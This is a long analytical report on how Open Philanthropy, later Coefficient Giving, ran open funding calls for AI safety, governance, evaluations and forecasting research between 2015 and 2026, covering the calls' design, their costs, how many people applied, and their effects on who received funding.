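Open Philanthropy first took part in a wide search for AI safety projects in 2015, when few mainstream computer scientists worked on the subject. That January the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and afterwards Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute soon announced an open call for about $6 million of the money. GiveWell described these grants as the first set explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

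Nearly 300 applicants responded, and the institute funded 37 projects, or about one in eight. One project, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how to get AI systems to explain their decisions, and another studied how to keep AI-driven weapons under human control. Open Philanthropy welcomed this variety because it thought nobody could yet know which research would matter.

Open Philanthropy hoped that being a possible second funder would give it more say in how the call was run. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its advisors. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. After the review panel met in late June, Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal in the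 panel's strongest group.

The extra money also got around a condition on Musk's gift, which the institute had to spend evenly at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel had chosen three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year and one-year projects costing $500,000, it would have used up the first year's money but left $500,000 unspent in each of the next two years. Lempel helped rework the budgets of about ten projects, sometimes by spreading a short project over a longer period.

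### One advisor's effect on the results

Amodei also sat on the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and 10 did. Staff thought, but weren't certain, that these 10 would have failed in the first round without him. Four eventually received grants and the panel rejected four others. Staff notes did not show whether the other two were rejected or withdrawn.

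Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei had improved the selection, since those proposals had passed a second review. But he was on the review panel, so the review wasn't independent of him. Open Philanthropy also didn't say how many proposals reached the second round, so it is hard to tell whether four out of 10 was a good result. Still, if staff were right, more than a tenth of the grants in a competition with nearly 300 applicants depended on one person speaking up for them.

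About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, although the panel might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Judging by first-year reports, which the grantees wrote themselves, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is some evidence that the call had not run out of good projects at $6 million.

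### The 2017 review and the relabelling problem

Daniel Dewey, by then on Open Philanthropy's staff, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It probably would not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. Although the call was open, eight grants, about a fifth of the total, went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway. Staff had not studied the projects in depth and had low confidence in these judgements. Dewey had also helped to run the call he was assessing.

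The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The grants may also have had wider effects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the grantees, persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls. But the institute's call would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy thought its money had added little to these benefits. Lempel believed that taking part had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

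The main concern in the review about future calls was that researchers would relabel their existing work. Staff had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue what the researchers would have done anyway. For example, someone who already studies why image classifiers make mistakes could add a page about dangerous AI, win a grant and carry on as before. The research might be excellent, but the grant would have led to very little extra safety work.

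Open calls are especially prone to relabelling because they state what the funder is looking for. Reviewers can't easily spot it, since a relabelled proposal and a sincere one may describe the same experiments. They would need to know what the applicant would do without the grant, which a close colleague making a referral might tell them. One possible benefit of relabelling is that a researcher who has to explain how their work relates to safety may become interested in the subject.

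Open Philanthropy was also surprised at how little the projects cost. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Some of these grants may have added money to research already under way.

The call's rules also pushed budgets down. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. It also capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for administration and buildings, at 15%. Some applicants didn't know whether they should negotiate this with their universities, and others couldn't tell which kinds of research were eligible.

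Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. GiveWell suggests that the grants may have been too small to justify the long application, and that this may be why the call funded little work on deep learning. Staff never got to ask these applicants why they withdrew, but they did speak to several others who were considering it, all of whom stayed in.

Open Philanthropy decided to ask people from the relevant field to check future application processes and messages to applicants before they went out. The institute had also paid multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire.

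### Funding doctoral students

The AI Fellows programme, which Open Philanthropy ran from 2018, supported people rather than projects, so applicants had less to relabel. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) says fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring them together once or twice a year, hoping to build a community of researchers who trusted one another and argued well.

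Current and incoming doctoral students in AI and machine learning could apply for the Open Phil AI Fellowship, even if they already had funding. The fellowship offered up to five years of support, with a $40,000 annual stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs (Bergal 2021). Staff looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. Applicants also needed letters of recommendation, which work much like referrals, except that every applicant has to supply them and the funder doesn't have to know the writers.

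| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Success rate | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | about 4% | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | about 5% | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | under 3% | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | 1% | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | not published | 11 | unknown | $1,840,000 |

Good Ventures first reported five fellows and $1.3 million for 2021, so one student presumably declined the fellowship or left. The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2021 while the number of fellows halved. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it chose so few that year. It may have lacked money for the programme, staff time or applicants it liked.

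Many of the fellows would have done well in any competition. The 2018 class included Noam Brown, who had created the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, a founding member of the project behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo. Students like these could probably have found other funding for their doctorates, so the fellowship's added value depended on whether it changed what they worked on. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a review that would answer this. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no classes after 2022.

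### The 2021 call for alignment projects

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy opened a call of its own for research on deep learning, the area that the 2015 call had largely missed. It wanted projects that could help with aligning AI systems more capable than their designers. The call listed four research directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as the sudden appearance of unexpected abilities;
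- better ways for people to give feedback to AI systems on tasks that are hard to judge;
- interpretability;
- making AI systems truthful, and honest about what they believe.

Before the launch, Open Philanthropy posted a draft on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and asked for comments. This followed the lesson of 2015, although staff said they were unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. The draft set a limit of $750,000 per project and a deadline of 1 December. The final call raised the limit to $1 million over two years and extended the deadline to 10 January 2022.

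Anyone could apply, including people in industry and independent researchers. Applicants submitted a project description of two to five pages, with a budget and an expected duration. They had to describe the project's steps, what they hoped to learn, and how that would reduce the risk of AI systems taking power from people. Open Philanthropy advised them to spend most of the proposal on the first two parts, but said staff would examine the third critically. This gave staff a chance to catch applicants who were relabelling work they had already planned, though a good writer could still make the connection convincing.

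Staff aimed to finish a first round of reviews by late February and make final decisions by late March, after any necessary follow-up questions or interviews. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months.

Grants from the call eventually totaled $16,604,737, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), which names 24 recipients. If that list is complete, the average grant was about $690,000, several times the average in 2015. All but one of the recipients were academics. Perhaps few independent researchers applied, or staff preferred professors, but Open Philanthropy didn't publish how many applications it received or where they came from.

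The results are relevant to the charge that Open Philanthropy favoured people near its own staff. Open Philanthropy first reported a total of $14,459,002 for this call, which matches the $14.4 million for professors in the list of large grants that someone posted in reply to the 2023 criticism thread. Only four of the 24 recipients worked in the Bay Area, three at Stanford and one at Berkeley. Much of the list's evidence against the charge therefore came from an open call, and is of little use in judging the grants that staff found through people they knew.

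Ajeya Cotra, who later ran the technical grantmaking, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that most grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 had been based on rules of thumb, such as whether someone was "a cool researcher" who cared about AI safety. She thought this was reasonable but unsatisfying, and wanted staff to be able to explain how a line of research would solve a particular problem. Her dissatisfaction was part of the reason she had stayed out of technical grantmaking for years, so she was mostly describing her colleagues' work.

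Cotra had even less time for such explanations when she started making grants herself. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and hundreds of people lost grants that its charitable foundation had promised them, or feared they would. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for applications from those affected, and Cotra made her first 50 or so grants in roughly six weeks.

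### The 2023 calls on what AI systems can do

A year later, in November 2023, Cotra's team launched two calls that addressed a disagreement about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can be built into agents that use tools and carry out a series of steps. Some experts thought such agents would soon outperform people at nearly every job, while others expected only modest effects.

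The larger call funded benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, that could show who was right. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra describes it as by far the narrowest technical call Open Philanthropy had issued until then, and the most thoroughly justified.

Before launching, she checked whether other people thought the calls would do harm. Better measurements could speed up AI development by attracting investment or helping researchers improve their systems. She worried about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can take a risky step alone. The most optimistic person then tends to take it, even if most of the others think it is a mistake.

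In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra (2023) surveyed 47 senior people who worked on catastrophic risks from AI. Thirty replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority of the 47 would still have been in favour. However, Cotra chose whom to ask, and those who agreed to be named included two of her colleagues and her husband, Paul Christiano. She also asked likely critics, including Nate Soares of MIRI, who answered that he had no idea, partly because he thought such tests could give people a false sense of security.

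Anyone could send an expression of interest, but their project had to produce a set of tasks for AI agents and the results of at least one agent attempting them. Open Philanthropy ruled out tests of chatbots that only answer questions, tests of whether systems refuse harmful requests, and projects mainly about building better agents. It offered between $300,000 and $3 million over six months to two years.

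In this call, Open Philanthropy looked above all for benchmarks with three qualities. A high score should indicate real ability outside the test. At least some tasks should be hard enough to matter, such as work that takes a human expert several hours. (The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested asking a system to make a million dollars.) And scores should rise gradually as systems improve, so that people get some warning. Open Philanthropy would accept benchmarks with these qualities even if they were expensive to run or needed human graders.

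Cotra had described the work she wanted as similar to that of ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. But she initially made ARC Evals ineligible because Christiano ran its parent organisation. This dealt firmly with the conflict of interest, though it excluded a group already doing this work.

The second call covered almost any other research on the real-world effects of language models, including surveys of users, trials testing whether AI makes workers more productive, and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy warned that it was more likely to reject these proposals and might take longer to investigate them, because they would vary more in how well they served its aims.

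Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants, and the broader call in May 2024 after making $2 million. It cared more about benchmarks and told people to use that call if their idea fitted, so the difference doesn't prove that narrow calls attract better proposals. It didn't publish the number of applications for either call.

### Agent builders as grantees

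A forum post, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (2024), objected that two of the benchmark grants used safety money to help people whose main work made AI more capable. One gave $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan, who wrote that his goal was to build intelligent agents. The other gave $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon for a project led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company developing an AI software engineer.

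This is close to the relabelling problem, because researchers who build agents already need ways to test them. Max Nadeau, who worked on the call, had said at its launch webinar that grantees would have to put some effort into building a capable agent, but that he expected most of the work to go into measurement. One commenter wrote under the post that a funder can tell whether people did a good job on a benchmark, unlike with much research. They also suspected that most projects of this kind turn out underwhelming.

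In a later call, Coefficient Giving reports that British and American government institutes used two of the funded benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. It also acknowledges that some existing benchmarks were already too easy, or nearly so. On LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, one Anthropic model had matched or beaten human experts in two of five categories. Cotra had thought at the outset that the funded benchmarks would stop being useful within two to three years.

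### Topics, forms and reviewers

A narrow call makes it harder for applicants to relabel their work because they have to produce something specific, but it misses the same kinds of opportunities as a staff search. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call asked for proposals within four directions, but Chelsea Finn of Stanford received a grant under "Other".

A longer application form wastes more of rejected applicants' time. Suppose 400 people apply for 25 grants, and each full proposal takes 30 hours. The applicants spend 12,000 hours in total, or 480 per grant. If they first send a form that takes three hours, and staff invite only 80 full proposals, the total falls to 3,600 hours, or 144 per grant. Open Philanthropy moved towards short initial forms, and its 2025 technical call began with one of 300 words. However, an unusual idea is hard to judge in 300 words, so staff may rely more on whether they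 recognise the applicant's name.

The role of outside experts also changed. In 2015 they chose the winners. In 2021 two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, helped write the research directions (abergal, 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*). In 2023 Open Philanthropy thanked 13 named outsiders for comments on a draft of the benchmark call. It did not describe an outside panel for the 2021 or 2023 call, so staff seem to have made the final choice.

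Some of the outsiders had come in through earlier calls. Evans had led one of the projects funded in 2015. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, who commented on the 2023 draft, was a grantee from the 2021 call. Ruth Fong won a fellowship as a doctoral student in 2018 and a grant from the 2021 call as a researcher at Princeton. He He of New York University also received money from the 2021 call, and later helped lead a $2,077,350 project on a benchmark for AI agents' hacking abilities. A funder already knows the people who won its earlier calls, so if it wants to keep finding new people, it has to keep advertising beyond its past grantees. The last slide of the webinar *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* (2023) included the line "Tell your friends!"

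## Running large open calls for AI governance and technical safety

The 2023 calls were for particular kinds of research on language models. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team opened a much broader one, for almost any work that might help governments, companies or the public deal with catastrophic risks from AI. Anyone in any country could apply. Open Philanthropy hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, though it warned that staff might have to pause it if they couldn't keep up.

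Other teams were also turning to open calls. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) mentions two more from 2024, both run by the team that helps people enter the field. One funded work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI, and the other funded programmes and events about global catastrophic risks. Calls for technical safety research and for better tests of AI systems followed in early 2025. A smaller call on AI forecasting closed in February 2026.

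### How the governance call worked

Open Philanthropy wanted governance proposals in six subject areas:

- technical tools for governance, such as security standards for AI developers;
- government policies, worked out in enough detail for policymakers to debate and carry out;
- policies for leading AI companies, such as reporting incidents or accepting outside audits;
- international agreements and cooperation;
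- law, including who is liable when AI causes harm;
- analysis of how AI might develop and what could go wrong.

Staff would consider an exceptional proposal on another subject if it might reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Even an excellent study of how chatbots affect local newspapers, for example, would not have qualified.

Applicants could ask for money for a research project, a training or mentoring programme, general support, or other work, such as a conference or a database of AI incidents. General support had a higher bar and usually went to organisations with a strong record. For research, staff preferred people working with an established institution, such as a think tank or a university lab. People without a record could still apply with a well-defined project, and Open Philanthropy suggested that they name experienced advisers.

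The first step was an expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy said should take no more than an hour for someone who already had a plan. Staff aimed to answer everyone within three weeks and most people within one. They invited the more promising applicants to write a full proposal, which was supposed to take two to six hours, and aimed to answer that within three weeks too. If they liked the proposal, they introduced the applicant to a grant investigator, and the two could revise the plan and settle a budget. An applicant might therefore spend seven hours writing and wait six weeks before learning whether anyone would investigate the grant.

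At the expression-of-interest stage, staff looked mainly at whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, what the applicant had done before, and how good their strategic judgement seemed. For the full proposal, they also considered the project's risks, cost and scale. Applicants were supposed to show that they knew which risks mattered, rather than list everything that could go wrong. Staff also considered the burden a project would place on other people, including the time needed to evaluate it.

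Open Philanthropy usually preferred to start new grantees with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider a larger renewal if the work went well. It suggested that people who needed less than $200,000 a year try other funders first. This saves staff time, since a small grant can take nearly as long to investigate as a large one, but newcomers are the most likely to need small grants.

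Open Philanthropy advised existing grantees to contact the investigator who had handled their latest grant, who would tell them whether to fill in the form or do something else. This was sensible, because the investigator already knew their work. It also gave them an easier route than other applicants, who had no such contact and had to wait in a queue.

The call had no fixed number of grants. Staff planned to fund anything above their bar, or recommend it to another donor they advised. Applicants could choose whether to let staff share their materials with these donors.

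### Too many good applications

On 16 October 2024, Open Philanthropy said it was "thrilled" by how many strong applications it had received, but that the number had overwhelmed its staff. Staff would still read every submission, but they would now reject some applicants whom they would previously have invited to the next stage.

Most of the work in an open call comes after the first form, so keeping that form to one hour gives staff limited protection against overload. Suppose 400 people send an EOI, staff invite 100 of them to write full proposals, and they investigate 50. Reading the EOIs at 10 minutes each would take 67 hours, reading the proposals at two hours each would take 200, and investigating 50 grants at 30 hours each would take 1,500. Reading the EOIs twice as fast would save 33 hours, while halving the number of investigations would save 750.

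Raising the bar therefore cuts the workload effectively, but staff make many of the extra rejections after reading only a short form, when they know least about the project.

An applicant turned down in November 2024 might have had a weak idea, or one that staff would have pursued in August. Open Philanthropy did not plan to give feedback on most EOIs, so the applicant couldn't tell which. With very little work, staff could have sent a different standard reply to people they were rejecting only for lack of time, encouraging them to try another funder.

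The call stayed open for another 15 months, until Coefficient Giving closed it on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it was excited about the applications it had funded and expected its AI governance giving to keep growing, but wanted staff to spend more time on proactive grantmaking and less on this call. It thought it would probably open more governance calls, but had not decided when. Muehlhauser, whose team made the change, later wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he would rather have had enough staff to do both.

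The team had too many strong applications, yet it also complained that nobody good had applied to fill important gaps. Both were possible because applicants propose what they are already able and inclined to do. If the field lacks a good auditing firm, for example, a hundred good policy papers won't fill that gap.

In May 2026, Muehlhauser listed gaps that included a highly credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. The missing scorecard is good evidence for his view that staff sometimes have to recruit founders themselves. Open Philanthropy had already given a similar idea, a website tracking AI companies' safety commitments, as an example of work it might fund, but evidently this had not been enough to produce the scorecard he wanted.

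The auditors are weaker evidence, because the rules of the call may have caused part of the shortage that staff later set out to fix. Open Philanthropy had told applicants that it would generally discourage proposals for new organisations with broad aims. It would consider a new organisation built around one focused project, so a small auditing group could have applied, but a founder planning something larger might have read the rules and given up.

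### The 2025 technical safety call

The technical safety team opened its call only a few months after the governance team's overload notice, yet it made applying even easier, with an EOI of 300 words. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding in AI safety research, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure their project fitted. It also welcomed people who weren't sure they would accept a grant, such as a researcher who might take a job in industry instead of starting a university lab.

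Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could pay for computing, a single project, a new professor's lab, an existing research organisation or, with a higher bar, a new organisation. Graduate students could apply too. Because the minimum was lower, the call was open to many people whom the governance team would have sent to other funders first.

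Staff expected to answer each expression of interest within two weeks. Applicants who passed this stage then sent more detail about their research plans, organisation, timeline and budget. For a small grant, these details and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision. Larger grants needed more discussion.

Open Philanthropy also tried to address university overheads, which had confused applicants in 2015. It limited overheads to 10% of a project's direct costs and explained that if a university charged more, staff might be able to send the money through the university's gift office, because some universities waive overheads on gifts.

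In an earlier version of the call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy staff said they would try to decide within roughly two months of "your application". They later instead counted the two months from the full proposal, which they recommended sending within six weeks of an invitation. An applicant who waited two weeks for an answer to their expression of interest, spent six weeks on the proposal and then waited two months would get a decision about four months after first applying, with legal checks and payment still to follow.

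Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but Open Philanthropy kept the form open until 15 July for people staff had told to "revise and resubmit" their expressions of interest. Others could also apply during this time, but staff would respond more slowly and set a high bar, since most of the team had moved on to later stages. Open Philanthropy also dropped a 15 July deadline for full proposals because it wanted proposals to arrive at a steadier pace. It would keep considering them into August and September, but the bar would rise over time.

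"Revise and resubmit" improved on a plain rejection because it gave applicants a second chance to explain an idea that didn't fit easily into 300 words. The rising bar is harder to defend, because it meant staff could accept a proposal in May and turn down an equally good one in September. This favors people who hear about a call early and already have a plan, and people who talk regularly with grantmakers are more likely to be in that position.

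### How a list of topics can narrow a field

An open call lets people the funder doesn't know apply, but it also steers them towards subjects the funder has chosen. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 technical research areas were biased towards subjects its grant evaluators knew. It put a star beside eight areas it was especially eager to fund and a dagger beside three for which it had a high bar. It advised applicants considering more than one area to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star.

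A researcher with one idea in a starred area and another in a daggered one will probably write up the starred idea. If they win a grant, they may spend the next two years working on it, publishing papers and training students in the same subject. The funder never sees the other idea, even as a rejected application.

The markings also made the call a worse test of demand for funding, which Open Philanthropy wanted to measure, because they told people which subjects to avoid. If few proposals arrived in a daggered area, staff couldn't tell whether few people wanted to work on it or many had followed the advice.

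With the call, Open Philanthropy published what it called an "opinionated" guide to the 21 areas. The guide linked to hundreds of papers and blog posts and suggested about a hundred projects. Open Philanthropy hoped it would help technical people who were new to alignment research. It probably did, but a reading list from the field's largest funder also gives newcomers a strong hint about which subjects will be funded.

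The list drew on more than the staff's existing preferences. According to MATS, writing a section of a call usually involves a long literature review and gathering opinions from many people outside the team. Open Philanthropy also asked readers of the guide to comment on its priorities, though people who comment on such a guide tend to follow the field already.

The high bar was most awkward for research on superintelligence. Open Philanthropy wrote that many current safety techniques would probably fail once AI became far more capable than people, and that solving this seemed to require fundamental research, yet it gave a dagger to entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. This wasn't quite a contradiction, because some of the more theoretical areas had no dagger and one had a star. As with MIRI's work, staff may have doubted that they could judge the more unusual proposals.

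Publishing the markings was better than keeping them private, because inviting every kind of proposal while quietly rejecting nearly all of some kinds would have wasted a lot of people's time. Removing the daggers also wouldn't have made the staff better at judging the work. For that, Open Philanthropy would have needed evaluators or advisors who knew those subjects, or another funder with different tastes. It did list other funders in the call.

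The governance call favoured people who knew how the funder thought. Open Philanthropy told applicants that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, and suggested some reading. It also valued applicants who were "scope sensitive", meaning they paid attention to the size of a problem or benefit. People in the effective altruism movement would recognise that phrase, but an experienced trade negotiator might not. But Open Philanthropy also said it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

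### Why technical safety giving more than tripled

In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that the technical call had helped raise technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025.

He added that staff had changed the approval process for this call so the team could move faster, and that other teams were considering a similar change. He did not describe the change when he explained the increase, but it may have been an early version of the single sign-off that Oehlsen reported in 2026.

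The call probably accounts for a good part of the increase in giving, but not all of it. Giving rose by $111 million, nearly three times the $40 million that staff had planned to spend through the call. They were free to spend more, and may have spent a lot more, but Berger gave no figure for the call's grants. Some of the call's money may also have gone out after 2025, because staff were willing to consider proposals in September, wanted about two months to decide on each, and legal checks followed.

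The 2024 figure was also unusually low. Berger wrote in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy had been spending too slowly on technical safety and was "now playing catchup". Ajeya Cotra had decided to focus on tracking AI progress instead of making these grants. Open Philanthropy tried and failed to hire a senior outsider with long technical experience, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro in late 2024. It then built up a team under him. A larger team would probably have made many more grants in 2025 even without an open call.

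Open Philanthropy had also held back because it was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. In hindsight, Berger thought staff had been too slow to notice how AI progress was changing the value of this research. As language models improved, researchers could run experiments on dangers that people had previously only speculated about, such as AI systems trying to preserve themselves. This meant there was more work worth funding, however staff found it. By early 2025, staff thought the main shortages were of money and talent, whereas previously there had been too few useful lines of research.

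Open calls contributed to technical giving in both 2024 and 2025, so comparing the two years doesn't show giving with and without a call. In 2024 the technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, the subject of one of the 2023 calls. If all of that counts towards the $46 million in technical giving that year, benchmarks made up more than half of the total and everything else came to about $21 million. In that case, grants from other sources must also have grown in 2025, unless that year's call accounted for about $136 million.

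A breakdown of the 2025 grants by route would largely settle whether the open call reached people the staff would otherwise have missed. It would have to separate strangers who found the call themselves from researchers whom an investigator had told to apply, because both would count as applicants to the open call but only the strangers would be evidence of that reach.

### The calls on evaluations and forecasting

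Open Philanthropy ran a separate call in early 2025 for work on capability evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do. In February, it began directing people who found its closed benchmark call to this one. It said grants would range from $200,000 to $5 million and applications would stay open until 1 April.

Coefficient Giving made the case for the call in *Capability evaluations are not on track*, arguing that governments and companies were starting to rely on tests that weren't good enough. Some AI companies had promised to take specific safety measures if their systems developed certain dangerous capabilities, but such promises are of little use if nobody can tell when a system has those capabilities.

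Staff wanted work in three areas. The first was harder tests of abilities that might lead to a catastrophe, such as automating AI research or carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. The second was research on how to run tests and predict future results, and the third was ways for outside testers to examine AI models without making the models easier to steal.

The rules for new benchmarks were stricter than in 2023. Applicants had to show how the ability they were testing could contribute to a global catastrophe. The tasks also had to be difficult, and would probably need to take world-class experts days or longer. Staff hoped for tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a system could cause serious harm. A low score on an easier test may be reassuring, but a high score shows only that a harder test is needed.

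Applicants did not spread out evenly across the three areas. A week before the deadline, staff had many strong benchmark proposals but still saw easy opportunities in the other two areas, so one of them posted a list of project ideas to encourage more applications. Staff running an open call can review applications as they arrive and advertise for the kinds that are missing.

The forecasting call was smaller. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $8–10 million on AI systems that make or improve forecasts, and on tests and tools that help people reason well. Grants would usually be between $100,000 and $1 million. The call closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which was running the call.

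Staff contacted all applicants and continued to review their proposals, but expected to fund fewer projects than they had announced. Coefficient Giving lists the fund as inactive from 30 March, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund.

Applicants had spent time on proposals because of a budget that then shrank, though perhaps nobody had decided to close the fund while people were still applying. Coefficient Giving could avoid this by setting the money aside before it opens a call, so that a change of plan affects only later rounds. Staff might then have to spend the money on a subject they now think less important. But keeping the promise would have cost the organisation little, since the whole planned budget was at most about 1% of what it directed in 2025.

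### Slow replies and missing feedback

The four calls differed a good deal in what they asked of applicants and how they ended:

| Call | First form | Target for first reply | Usual grant | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | EOI, up to an hour | Three weeks | $200,000 to $2 million a year | Higher bar from October 2024; closed January 2026 |
| Technical safety | EOI, 300 words | Two weeks | $50,000 to $5 million | Closed April 2025, with a grace period until July |
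| Capability evaluations | EOI, up to an hour | Two or three weeks | $200,000 to $5 million | Closed April 2025 |
| AI forecasting | Short proposal | Six to eight weeks | $100,000 to $1 million | Closed February 2026; fund wound down that spring |

The evaluations call has two response-time targets because Open Philanthropy's announcement said two weeks near the top and three weeks further down. The mistake is small, but it would matter to an applicant deciding whether to follow up after 15 days.

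All the reply times were only aims. For the governance, evaluations and forecasting calls, Open Philanthropy warned that staff might need longer if applications surged or if they had to consult outside advisors. People with unusual projects were therefore more likely to wait, because staff need advisors for those projects but could assess work in familiar areas themselves.

In the same three calls, Open Philanthropy told applicants not to expect feedback on most rejections, because it wanted to concentrate on the best proposals and answer everyone promptly. In the made-up example with 400 EOIs, spending 10 minutes on feedback for each of the 300 rejections would take 50 hours. That isn't trivial for an overloaded team, but far less than the time spent on investigations.

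Feedback could help other funders as well as applicants. After Muehlhauser gave reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap, a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggested telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. Another donor could then fund the projects Coefficient Giving liked but had no time to investigate, and be more careful with those it had investigated and rejected. Applicants would have to agree to this, but the governance form already asked them whether staff could share their materials.

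By contrast, Coefficient Giving's team for effective careers, which funds groups that help people move into high-impact work, responded to a surge of good applications by funding far more than it had planned. Coefficient Giving reported in a 2026 newsletter that the number and quality of applications to the team's first call had surprised the staff, who gave about $13 million to 28 organisations. The governance team may not have been able to do the same, even with more money, because it had too few people to investigate grants.

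Since mid-2026 Coefficient Giving has opened more calls related to AI. One offered $10–30 million for work on global health and wellbeing as AI advances, with applications open until 21 August. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) warned the university's researchers that the money was for research, policy and other work to help ensure that people benefit from AI, especially in poorer countries, and not for building AI health tools. Coefficient Giving was also still accepting applications to Project Tailwind in the autumn. The broad governance and technical research calls do not appear to have direct successors yet.

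## How open calls changed who applies and who is funded

A large number of applications doesn't show that an open call reached outsiders, since the applications may come from researchers the staff already know, who would otherwise have sent an email. Even if outsiders do apply, the grants may still go to the same people as before.

Coefficient Giving has published very little about who applied to its large AI calls and who was funded. It hasn't said how many people applied to the governance or technical safety call, where they worked, or how many grants went to people its staff had never dealt with. Its AI fund page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, gives a total of more than 570 grants but not how many came through open calls.

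### More applicants

The technical call attracted a lot of people. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, a job advertisement from late 2025, mentions "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year, although applications had closed in April. The team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. It wanted more staff partly to reopen the call, perhaps permanently.

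We can't tell from this how much of the interest came from the call. Some of these researchers would have written to the funder anyway, and AI safety was growing quickly. The only AI programme with published application numbers covering several years is the old fellowship for doctoral students, where applications more than doubled between 2018 and 2021.

Other funders have published more about the applications they receive. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international programme that funds alignment research. The first round drew more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. ACX Grants, a competition run by the blogger Scott Alexander, takes proposals on almost anything, from screwworm control to AI policy. It received 654 applications in 2025, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025*.

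Coefficient Giving did give figures for one of its own calls in 2025, for "effective giving" organisations, which raise money for highly cost-effective charities.

| Call | Applications | Grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | more than 800 | 60 | about 7% |
| ACX Grants 2025 | 654 | 42 | about 6% |
| Effective giving, 2025 | about 40 | 11 | about 28% |
| Technical AI safety, 2025 | not published | not published | unknown |

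The effective giving call was much smaller, but the staff who ran it said it had helped them find organisations they wouldn't otherwise have seen. Few organisations do this kind of work, so 40 applications may have covered much of the field. The staff didn't say how many of the 11 grants went to the new organisations, so this is better evidence that the call changed who applied than that it changed who was funded.

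Staff also estimated that the grantees returned about five dollars for each dollar spent, after adjusting for the quality of the charities and for donations that would have happened anyway. The estimate for the whole effective giving portfolio was five to six dollars, so choosing from an open pool doesn't seem to have lowered the return much, if at all. AI safety has no comparable measure, so the technical team couldn't easily run the same check.

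The same team decided against a call for charity incubators, which help people start new charities. It thought there were too few credible incubators for a broad call to find strong new ones.

### Different applicants

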